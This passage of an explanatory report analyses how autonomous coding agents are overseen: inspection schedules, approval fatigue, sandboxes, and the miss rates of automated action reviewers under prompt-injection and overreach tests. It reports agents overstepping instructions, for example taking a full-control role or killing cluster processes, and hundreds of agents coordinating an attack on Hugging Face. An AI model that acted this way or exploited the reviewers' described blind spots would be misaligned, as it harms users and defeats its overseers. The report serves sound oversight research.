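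A rough estimate of the failure rate h is good enough. If the true rate is four times the estimate, the chosen interval is twice as long as it should be, but the cost is only 25% above the minimum. Because of the square root, a fourfold rise in damage per hour only halves the best interval.

The formula assumes that every inspection finds every failure. If each inspection has an independent chance q of finding a failure that is present, the average delay rises from T/2 to T(1/q − 1/2). If q is one half, the best interval in the example falls to about 3.7 hours and the cost rises to $33 an hour. More frequent inspections don't help much if each one misses the failure for the same reason. Yuvanelis read the same misleading summary on more than one morning, and reading it every hour would not have revealed anything more.

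Acting on a discovery also takes time, and a response time of r hours adds hdr to the hourly cost no matter how often anyone inspects. If responders needed five and a half hours to act, as they did at OpenAI on 19 July, the example would cost another $16.50 an hour, which is more than the damage done while waiting for an inspection at the best interval. A team in that position would gain more from giving someone the authority and tools to stop a run than from inspecting more often.

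Automatic monitoring makes each check cheaper. If a check costs 60 cents instead of $60, the best interval falls to 38 minutes and the total cost to under $2 an hour. But if one check in a hundred raises a false alarm that takes $60 worth of a person's time, the average cost of a check doubles and the best interval rises to 54 minutes. Each agent would then trigger a false alarm about every four days, which is manageable for one agent but not for a hundred.

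### Damage that spreads or can't be undone

The formula also assumes that a failure does the same damage in its tenth hour as in its first, which was not true of the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues found that over 50 agents had joined the new message board within hours of its first message. Roughly 1,200 eventually used it, and about 700 took part in the attack. When one agent found a way in, others could copy it.

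To see what spreading does to the best interval, suppose that damage still starts at $300 an hour but that the hourly rate doubles every two hours. The other numbers stay the same. The table gives the total cost per hour of inspections and damage:

| Time between inspections | Steady damage | Damage rate doubling every two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $62 | $62 |
| 4 hours | $21 | $25 |
| 6.3 hours | $19 | $32 |
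| 16 hours | $28 | $393 |
| 24 hours | $39 | $4,255 |

When damage spreads instead of building up steadily, the best interval between checks falls only from 6.3 hours to about 3.9, but the penalty for looking too late becomes much larger. The 16-hour row represents the developer at the online shop, who leaves at 5 p.m. and comes back at 9 a.m. Leaving the agent alone all night costs her only $9 an hour more than the best schedule if a failure does steady damage, but over $360 an hour more if the damage spreads. The kind of damage an agent could do overnight therefore matters more than exactly how long it is left alone.

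Real failures eventually stop doubling. Activity on the agents' message board peaked on 11 July and had dropped significantly by the end of 13 July, partly because many of the runs had ended. By the time of OpenAI's alert on 19 July, most of the damage to Hugging Face was several days old. Waiting another week might have added little damage, but a check on the morning of 11 July could have prevented much of it.

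The formula also fails when harm is irreversible. If a failure causes its whole loss at once, for example by publishing customer records, later inspection can't reduce that loss. Suppose one failure in a hundred is of this kind and costs $200,000. Whether someone looks every hour or once a week, this adds $20 an hour to the example, more than all the other costs combined at the best interval. Only safeguards that act beforehand can lower that figure, such as a limit on what the agent can reach or a check before the action runs.

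Other mistakes can be reversed for a while. If each one becomes permanent after an hour, inspections every 6.3 hours will catch only about one in six in time. Inspecting at regular intervals is wasteful when it is known when mistakes will become permanent. If the online shop sends out its invoices at six every morning, an inspection at half past five is more useful than several spread through the night.

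## Why people stop reading approval prompts

For most of the history of coding agents, users checked an agent's actions in advance by answering permission prompts. The agent pauses and asks its user to approve one action, such as a command that installs software or deletes a folder, and the user allows or refuses it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many such requests.

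How well people review approval prompts matters even for unattended runs, when nobody is there to answer them. A developer who lets an agent work alone overnight gives up this check, and how much she loses depends on what she would have caught.

### Many prompts, almost all harmless

Suppose the developer at the online shop stays at her desk and approves every command herself. If she answers 100 prompts a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, she will see a dangerous prompt about once every 100 working days. If she needs 20 seconds to read each prompt properly, she will spend about 56 hours reading for every dangerous one she sees. At $60 an hour, that costs over $3,300, not counting the interruptions to her other work.

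Reading approval prompts carefully is worth the effort if the agent can reach the customer database. If the agent works in a sandbox that holds nothing of value, the reviewer is right to approve prompts without reading them closely. But both situations call for the same click, and a habit formed in the sandbox may carry over to other settings.

Reviewers also learn from experience to ignore their doubts. Suppose that one in 10,000 commands is dangerous, and that 90% of dangerous commands look suspicious, but so do 2% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 prompts, about 200 harmless commands will look suspicious, so a reviewer who investigates a suspicious command has less than a 1 in 200 chance of finding a real danger.

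Approval prompts often give users too little information to judge an action. Most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs. More informative displays exist, but products mostly use them for file edits and whole plans. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The study examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. Because the study looked only at failures, it can't show how often prompts prevented harm.

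Even attentive people disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who labeled 125 agent actions reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some approvals that look careless may therefore reflect differences of judgment.

### What older research on attention found

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more and more signals from submarines as their watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory, using a test that Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved one step every second, and observers had to report each time it skipped a step. It did so 12 times in 20 minutes, so only 1% of its movements were signals. Observers missed many more signals after the first half hour, and their performance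 stayed low for as long as they continued. A half-hour break restored it completely. Telling observers when to expect more signals had no effect, but urging them by telephone to try harder improved their performance sharply.

Many later experiments confirmed this decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the National Academies, reports that accuracy in Mackworth's test had fallen by about 10% after 30 minutes. It also reports that people miss more signals when signals are rarer and when harmless events come faster. A busy agent creates both conditions. In the online shop example, dangerous prompts are a hundred times rarer than Mackworth's skipped steps.

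Researchers distinguish between people's ability to tell signals from harmless events and their readiness to report them. In many vigilance studies, participants missed more signals as their readiness fell, but their ability did not decline. They may have learned how rare the signals were. Similarly, a developer may be able to recognize a dangerous deletion but approve it because she no longer expects to see one. Showing her dangerous prompts more often, even fake ones, might help more than a break.

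An agent waits until its user responds to a prompt, whereas someone watching a radar screen can stop paying attention without anyone noticing. Yet requiring a response does not ensure that the user pays attention. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how managers of automated industrial plants tried to hold their operators' attention by making them keep a log, but people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Users can approve prompts in the same way, since clicking a button takes even less thought than keeping a log.

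Bainbridge also pointed out that an operator who pays full attention may still be unable to check the machine. A company automates a process because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check the machine. An operator whose judgment isn't good enough to make the decisions probably can't tell which of the machine's decisions are acceptable. A developer is in much the same position when she asks an agent for a database command she couldn't have written herself. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to watch for rare faults, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails.

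A related weakness is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's advice over other evidence. It leads people to follow bad advice and to miss problems that the system didn't point out. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the research and found this bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions did not prevent it. The review also found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, as happens when developers use an agent so that they can work on something else.

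### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct test of how people answer permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, its separate AI model that reviews an agent's actions and allows or blocks them.

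The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

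| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a tester and auto mode had both reviewed every command, and either could have blocked it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. Adding the person would have raised detection by only about 0.6 percentage points.

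This is far less than the usual argument for combining people and machines would suggest. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that a person and an AI reviewer can be much safer together than either alone if they tend to miss different things. If their errors are independent, a person who catches 80% of hazards and an AI that catches 60% together miss only 8%. The errors overlapped in Anthropic's experiment, where the testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed.

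The testers added so little mainly because they caught only about one danger in seven. The overlap between their misses and auto mode's mattered less. With independent errors, they would have caught about 16 of auto mode's 116 misses instead of 6, and detection would have risen by 1.5 points. Catching half of the misses would have added 5.5 points, so a second reviewer is worth having if that person really reads the commands.

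Tiredness during the session explains only a small part of the result. If all the testers had done as well as those who saw the dangerous command early, they would still have approved it about 83% of the time. They may have brought a habit of clicking through prompts from earlier work, failed to understand the commands, or seen no reason to care. The size of the decline is also uncertain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different stages. Anthropic doesn't explain how the moment for the switch was chosen. If fast clickers reached more prompts than careful readers, they would be overrepresented in the late results, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

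The testers probably caught fewer dangerous commands than they would in their own work, because they used an environment built for the study, where a destructive command could not destroy anything they valued. Developers protecting a live billing system would surely be more careful, though they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode's rate. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

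The comparison with auto mode is weaker than the finding that human testers scored 13.6%. Anthropic tested its own product and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Its account of the experiment gives no false alarm rate, and a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Clearly dangerous commands may also be easier for an automatic reviewer to judge than cases that depend on what the user meant. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and Anthropic warned at the time that auto mode could not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which promotes a competing method, found that with auto mode as the reviewer, harm still occurred in 14.8% of tasks on one benchmark and 62.7% on another.

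### Approval in everyday work

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it believes that many of these users click by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish this, because a careful user and a careless one could have the same rate. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only dangerous commands would approve 99.99% of them. Most of the 3% that users refuse would then have some other fault, such as a poor approach to the task.

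Anthropic contrasts this with plans, which users reject 39% of the time. This suggests that people do read plans, which are written in ordinary language and arrive before users have turned to something else. But the gap may be due as much to plans containing more to object to as to the attention people give them. If users objected to each step of a plan as often as they refuse a single command, they would reject 26% of plans with ten steps and 39% of plans with 16.

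Many users reduce the number of prompts they see by creating standing permissions, which are rules that let the agent run certain kinds of command without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% who allow whole programming languages, such as Python. Allowing Python is hardly narrower than allowing any shell command, because a Python program can also delete files or send data away. At some point, 62% of users had switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. These shortcuts select commands by name rather than by danger, so users stop seeing prompts for harmful commands as well as harmless ones.

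The best evidence from outside the AI companies is *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers. It covered seven types of action, and 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 36% for access to the internet and other connected services, and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Among developers who closely read most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

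Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were less careful with approvals. Of these developers, 70% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than others did. The one encouraging result was that people who inspect diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands, changes to live systems and access to sensitive data without a close look.

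These answers come from volunteers describing their own habits, which people don't always notice. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom described approving commands without examining them. Several noticed their inattention only when something went visibly wrong. In a follow-up experiment, 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes introduced faults. They readily identified faulty work when a check failed, but they often missed faults that passed the checks and remained highly confident. Permission prompts have the same weakness, because a dangerous command produces no error message until someone has approved it.

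Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as the deletion of rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

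These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 63 did serious unrequested harm, and the safety system flagged all 63. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the harmful share would be 6.3%. If it flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because they ran longer and contained more unusual commands, the harmful share would be 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. If the system instead flagged a smaller share of auto mode sessions than of manual ones, auto mode's real advantage would be larger than the percentages suggest. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, so these percentages don't show which mode does less harm per session.

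Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so manual sessions may include more work that could cause serious harm. Some of the harmful actions in those sessions may also have run under standing permissions, without anyone seeing a prompt. The 6.3% shows that a session under manual approval can still do serious harm, but it doesn't measure how often a person looked at the harmful command and approved it.

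### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

Besides causing fatigue, approval prompts might make people worse at judging an agent's actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". To judge an agent's actions, a person has to know the subject, follow what the agent is doing and think slowly about each important decision. Approving a stream of routine requests encourages quick, automatic answers instead. The agent also does the work the person would have practiced on, so existing skills fade and beginners may never acquire them.

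Approvals from tired users may create a feedback loop. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems using signs of user approval, and a tired user is more likely to accept a confident, fluent explanation without checking it. If a company treats that approval as a sign of good work, training will favor systems that produce such explanations, and the next user will have less reason to look closely. This can happen without anyone intending it, because users can approve bad work, as testers did when they approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

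The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is thinner than the evidence for a short-term decline in performance. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' own accounts and on studies of other activities, including one that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, but that doesn't show that they lost a skill, and Mackworth's observers recovered after half an hour. Losing a skill over months would be a different problem, which rest would not fix. Bainbridge saw an early form of it in industrial plants, where operators still relied on skills they had learned before automation, which their successors would not have.

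Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine, they argue, returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that the person must keep in mind. They say better explanations would not solve the problem, because explanations can create misplaced trust and do nothing about long hours. They also argue that oversight will still be necessary with better-behaved models, since flexible systems will always fail sometimes.

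Better models make dangerous actions rarer, which makes each one harder to notice, but the total harm can still fall. Suppose that dangerous actions fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 and that, as a result, the share people catch drops from 17% to 5%. The number that get through falls from 8.3 to 0.95 per 100,000 actions, almost a ninefold drop, even though people have become much worse at checking. The danger is greatest when a company gives an agent more access because it assumes that the person approving the agent's actions will catch its mistakes.

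Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, and the older research supports some better than others. Mackworth's results support enforced breaks and rotating shifts, but in Anthropic's experiment, full recovery would presumably have restored only the early rate of 17%. Training has a poor record of reducing automation bias, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that knowing about incidents leads to closer review. Regular practice without AI is more promising, but it addresses the loss of skill rather than inattention.

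Other proposals deliberately make approval take more effort. A reviewer might have to write down her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or state what assumption her approval depends on. These steps could help with a few important decisions but would be unbearable at every prompt. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. Users can also switch the prompts off. Anthropic says that the company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to do so.

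A company could check whether anyone is reading the prompts by planting errors in them, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. It could put a fake dangerous command in one of every 100 prompts and make sure that the command never runs. Anthropic inserted one per session. The developer at the online shop would see about one a day. This might also improve her attention, because people who practice with frequent signals in vigilance experiments do better afterwards, even when the signals become rare. Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. A company could reduce that risk by telling its developers that it, not the agent, wrote the fake commands. It would also have to decide what to do with the scores, which amount to surveillance of its staff.

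The most direct remedy is to ask less often and about more important things. Mitchell and colleagues suggest setting limits within which an agent may act freely, automating checks that need no judgment, and grouping related changes for review. In the example with one dangerous prompt in 10,000, a filter that removed 99% of the harmless prompts and none of the dangerous ones would leave about 101 prompts, one of them dangerous. The developer would have time to read each one carefully. No real filter is that good, and any dangerous action it let through would run without a person seeing it.

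Mitchell and colleagues also recommend separating the person who approves an action from the person who benefits from it. A developer who approves her own agent's commands wants the task finished, and each refusal delays it. A colleague who isn't waiting for the result would have less reason to hurry, but would need time to understand the task. Few teams can spare someone to read commands all day.

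### Interrupting instead of approving

In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions one by one than newcomers do, but interrupt it nearly twice as often, so they may be overseeing it better than their approvals alone would suggest. Anthropic argues that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", not approving every action.

The extra interruptions are evidence against the idea that long use simply makes people passive. But people who reach hundreds of sessions chose to keep using the product and may have been more engaged from the start. The figures compare users with different levels of experience and don't measure whether anyone became better or worse at spotting danger.

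People also interrupt mostly for reasons other than danger. In Anthropic's data, the most common reasons after missing context and slowness were that users had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%). In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers gave a misunderstood task or wrong direction as a main reason for stepping in, while 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A higher interruption rate is therefore good evidence that people are following the work, but much weaker evidence that they would stop a harmful action.

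An interruption also has to come in time. If an agent heads in the wrong direction for ten minutes, its user has many chances to notice, but a command that deletes a database may finish before she has read it. When the developer at the online shop goes home at five, she can no longer interrupt anything, but every standing permission she has granted still applies.

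## Sandboxes and automated reviewers in place of the approving person

When no one is present to approve an agent's actions, software has to decide which ones may run. Makers of coding agents usually do this in layers. A sandbox sets limits within which the agent can work freely. Fixed rules always allow or always refuse certain kinds of action. A separate AI model, called an automated action reviewer, judges the remaining actions.

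OpenAI added a reviewer called Auto-review to Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates its effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions by agents inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 needed something outside it and would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

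In this example, the reviewer cuts interruptions from 720 to three, though the proportions depend on the work and the sandbox settings. The snapshot does not measure harm. A careful person might have refused some of the 713 approved actions, and no reviewer checked the other 9,280 actions.

### Limits that need no judgment

According to OpenAI, the operating system enforces Codex's sandbox by starting each command with reduced permissions, which also apply to every process the command starts. By default, commands can read files almost anywhere on the computer, but they can write only in the folder where the agent is working and can't reach the internet. Users can set the file and network limits themselves (Bolin, 2026, *Inside the Codex sandbox*). Both kinds of limit are necessary because, as Anthropic points out, an agent with an open network connection could send out any sensitive file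 it can read, and an agent with unlimited file access could undo the network limits.

A sandbox works without anyone needing to guess what the agent intends. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a password that never enters the sandbox. The agent can't leak it, whether because of a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. In Claude Code, the sandbox also cut permission prompts by 84%.

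How well a sandbox protects the machine depends on its settings. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers shell commands but not the agent's built-in file and web tools. Even when it is on, commands can read most files on the machine, including those where developers commonly keep login credentials, unless the user blocks access. The developer at the online shop should therefore check what her sandbox covers before she goes home.

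A tight sandbox also interrupts the agent's work, because somebody has to open a route to each new service it needs. Each route allows more than it may seem to. Anthropic now treats an approved web address as permission for everything the agent could do there, including uploads. Isolation can also hide the agent from a company's own security software, which makes problems more likely to go undetected for a long time.

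Fixed rules cover actions that the sandbox leaves possible. In the version of auto mode that Anthropic described in March 2026, the agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because people can check and undo those edits through version control. Users can add their own rules. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a rule that denies an action applies in every mode, even the one that otherwise skips all checks. Auto mode suspends standing permissions that are broad enough to run any code, such as those for all Python commands. The reviewer is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. To take one of those actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

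In the tax repair, the developer told the agent to leave the rest of the billing code alone. But that code is in the project folder, so under these rules the reviewer would never see an edit to it. Unless the developer also writes a rule that denies edits to those files, she has to rely on the agent to obey overnight and on her own reading of the diff in the morning.

OpenAI's Auto-review feature answers requests that would otherwise go to a person, such as to open a blocked network connection or edit files outside the permitted folders. It does not change the sandbox (OpenAI, *Auto-review*).

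Auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. But the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that on 12 November, runs started from a script still began in manual mode, which expects a person to answer, so whoever sets up a nightly job has to choose another mode. They can use auto mode or a stricter mode that refuses every action that would have caused a prompt, unless a rule has approved it in advance.

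### How auto mode judges an action

Anthropic built the reviewer mainly to stop two kinds of failure. In overreach, the agent understands the goal but does things the user would not have allowed. In an honest mistake, it misjudges the effect of an action, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. Auto mode stopped one agent at Anthropic that was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full control of the account. It also stopped another that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster.

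The review has two steps. A fast filter answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the action again and reasons in writing before it decides. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second step reduced that to 0.4%. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower second step is seldom needed.

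The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, because they could persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't see the results that the agent's tools return, because they could contain prompt injections, which are instructions that someone plants in a web page or file for an AI model to read. A separate check scans those results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

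Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer other combinations of information. With the explanations and results included, the reviewer did worse on the company's test of overreach. When it saw only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly requested. The chosen design also has a drawback. If an agent cancels a computing job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whether the number came from a reliable list or the agent made it up. Anthropic has since given the reviewer selected facts, such as whether the destination of an upload is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

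The hardest part of the reviewer's job is to distinguish what the user wants from what the user has authorized. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent searches the cluster and picks the job with the most similar name, the agent is trying to do what the user wants, but it chose the target itself, and the job may belong to a colleague. Anthropic instructs the reviewer to treat anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. The question "can we fix this?" is not an order to fix it, and a request to clean up branches, which are parallel versions of the code, doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of them.

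### Error rates in the companies' own tests

A reviewer's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. Auto mode had a false alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17% on the 52 real cases of overreach. The fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of those cases, so the second look that removed most of the false alarms also let through some dangerous actions the filter had flagged.

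On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data out of the company, auto mode missed 5.7%, a third of its miss rate on the real cases. The two sets test different abilities. When an agent sends secrets to an unknown address, the reviewer only has to recognize the danger, because hardly any user would have asked for that. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, it took the user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as consent to overwrite the code's shared history.

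Synthetic cases are easy to produce in large numbers, while real overreach is rare and someone has to notice it first. The 52 real cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. With so few cases, a miss rate of 17% means about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The real cases are still the better guide to an ordinary night's work, because an overnight agent is more likely to misread its instructions than to steal data.

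A false alarm in auto mode usually doesn't end the run, because the agent receives the reason for the refusal and finds another way. But false alarms make it hard to tell from the number of denials how much good a reviewer does. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the company Gusto included a denial, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions would also have a 10% chance of including a denial.

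Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and missed 9.7%. They used synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. This doesn't show that Auto-review is better than auto mode, which had a 17% miss rate, because auto mode was tested on real cases. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% may not all be false alarms, because people approve some requests that they should refuse.

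Other scores depend heavily on which harms OpenAI counted. Auto-review caught 99.3% of prompt injections that aimed to run outside code, reveal secrets or upload files. When the test also covered destructive deletions and data tampering, it caught 90.2%. OpenAI says most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block, and its researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

### Outside tests that Anthropic arranged

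In a two-week pilot with Anthropic, the British AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the ones that got past auto mode. Anthropic made changes, and Apollo tested the reviewer again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

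That total includes the attacks that Anthropic had studied, so the unseen attacks are a better test. The improved reviewer caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its original miss rate on the unseen attacks was also 12%, its new rate would be about 8%. The attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted, so this figure isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

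Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, another testing company, to compare Claude Code with Codex. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. In each scenario, planted instructions were meant to make an agent do serious harm, such as committing fraud or leaking data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded.

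The test can't show which reviewer is better, because the models differed too much in how well they resisted the attacks on their own. With no reviewer, the attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. They succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time, and Auto-review prevented roughly two-thirds of those successful attacks. The test used the versions of July 2026, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

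### When the instructions leave the limits unsaid

University researchers tested newer versions and got far worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 operations tasks that involved canceling jobs, restarting services, and deleting stored files or old branches. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change in each task, but the request often left out some of the limits. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't mention that it may delete only the user's own.

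The automated reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that the answer key marked as forbidden, and they barely distinguished these from permitted actions. Codex's reviewer, for example, blocked 7% of the forbidden actions and 10% of the permitted ones.

In 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule that the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so a person with the same information might have approved them too. But by Anthropic's own standard, a reviewer should treat a target that the agent chose for itself as unauthorized, and Claude Code's reviewer didn't do this consistently. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 forbidden actions to it three times, it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

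Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated its limits, for example that the agent may delete only files that belong to a certain user and project. They submitted the same actions again:

| | Forbidden actions approved: original request | Forbidden actions approved: limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Permitted actions blocked: limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
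| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

One sentence reduced both misses and false alarms, although reducing one usually increases the other. Using a stronger reviewing model didn't reduce both. Misses didn't fall for Codex or Qwen Code. They fell to 1 in 24 for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict whenever an action reached the second step, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, its false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

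Letting the reviewer read the results of earlier commands helped only when the request stated the limits. In a common test with several models, stating the limits cut misses from 58% to 9%, and adding the earlier results cut them to 2%. Anthropic's choice to hide tool results therefore makes misses more likely when the user has stated clear limits, although it still protects against planted instructions.

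Some errors remained because a reviewer weighed how harmful an action was against whether it was permitted. With the limits stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and it approved 16 of them. It usually explained that the effect was small or reversible, though a colleague who lost files would probably disagree.

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits in the request, they attempted no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct, which a developer's own instructions may not be. The benchmark was also ambiguous by design, and the samples were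 small. Even so, a developer who takes ten minutes to write down what the agent may touch is likely to prevent more overreach than a better reviewer would.

### What a month of nightly runs leaves over

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a night for 30 nights and attempts something harmful once in 10,000 actions. It will make three harmful attempts a month on average. If a reviewer misses a share m of them, the expected number that get through is 3m, and the chance of at least one is about 1 − e^(−3m). The table applies this to several of the miss rates above:

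| Source of the miss rate | Miss rate | Harmful actions let through per month | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 100% | 3 | 95% |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code, limits unstated | 54% | 1.6 | 80% |
| Anthropic, real overreach | 17% | 0.5 | 40% |
| OpenAI, synthetic overreach | 9.7% | 0.3 | 25% |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code, limits stated | 8% | 0.24 | 21% |
| Anthropic, synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | 0.17 | 16% |

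If an agent attempts three harmful actions a month, a reviewer with a 17% miss rate would let about six through in a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agent can reach. If a sandbox makes two of the three monthly attempts impossible, the chance of harm in a month falls from 40% to 16%. Without the sandbox, the reviewer would need a miss rate of about 5.7% to achieve the same reduction.

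The calculation assumes that the agent gives up after a denial. If it tries again with a similar action, the reviewer may mistakenly approve it. If each attempt independently has a 17% chance of being missed, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 43%. This is one reason both companies stop a run after repeated denials.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the automated reviewer would wrongly deny about 120 actions in the month, or four a night, and correctly deny two or three in the whole month. A developer who reads the list of denied actions every morning would find about one real danger in 50 entries. That ratio is much better than with permission prompts, but still low enough for her to lose interest.

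### Following the whole run

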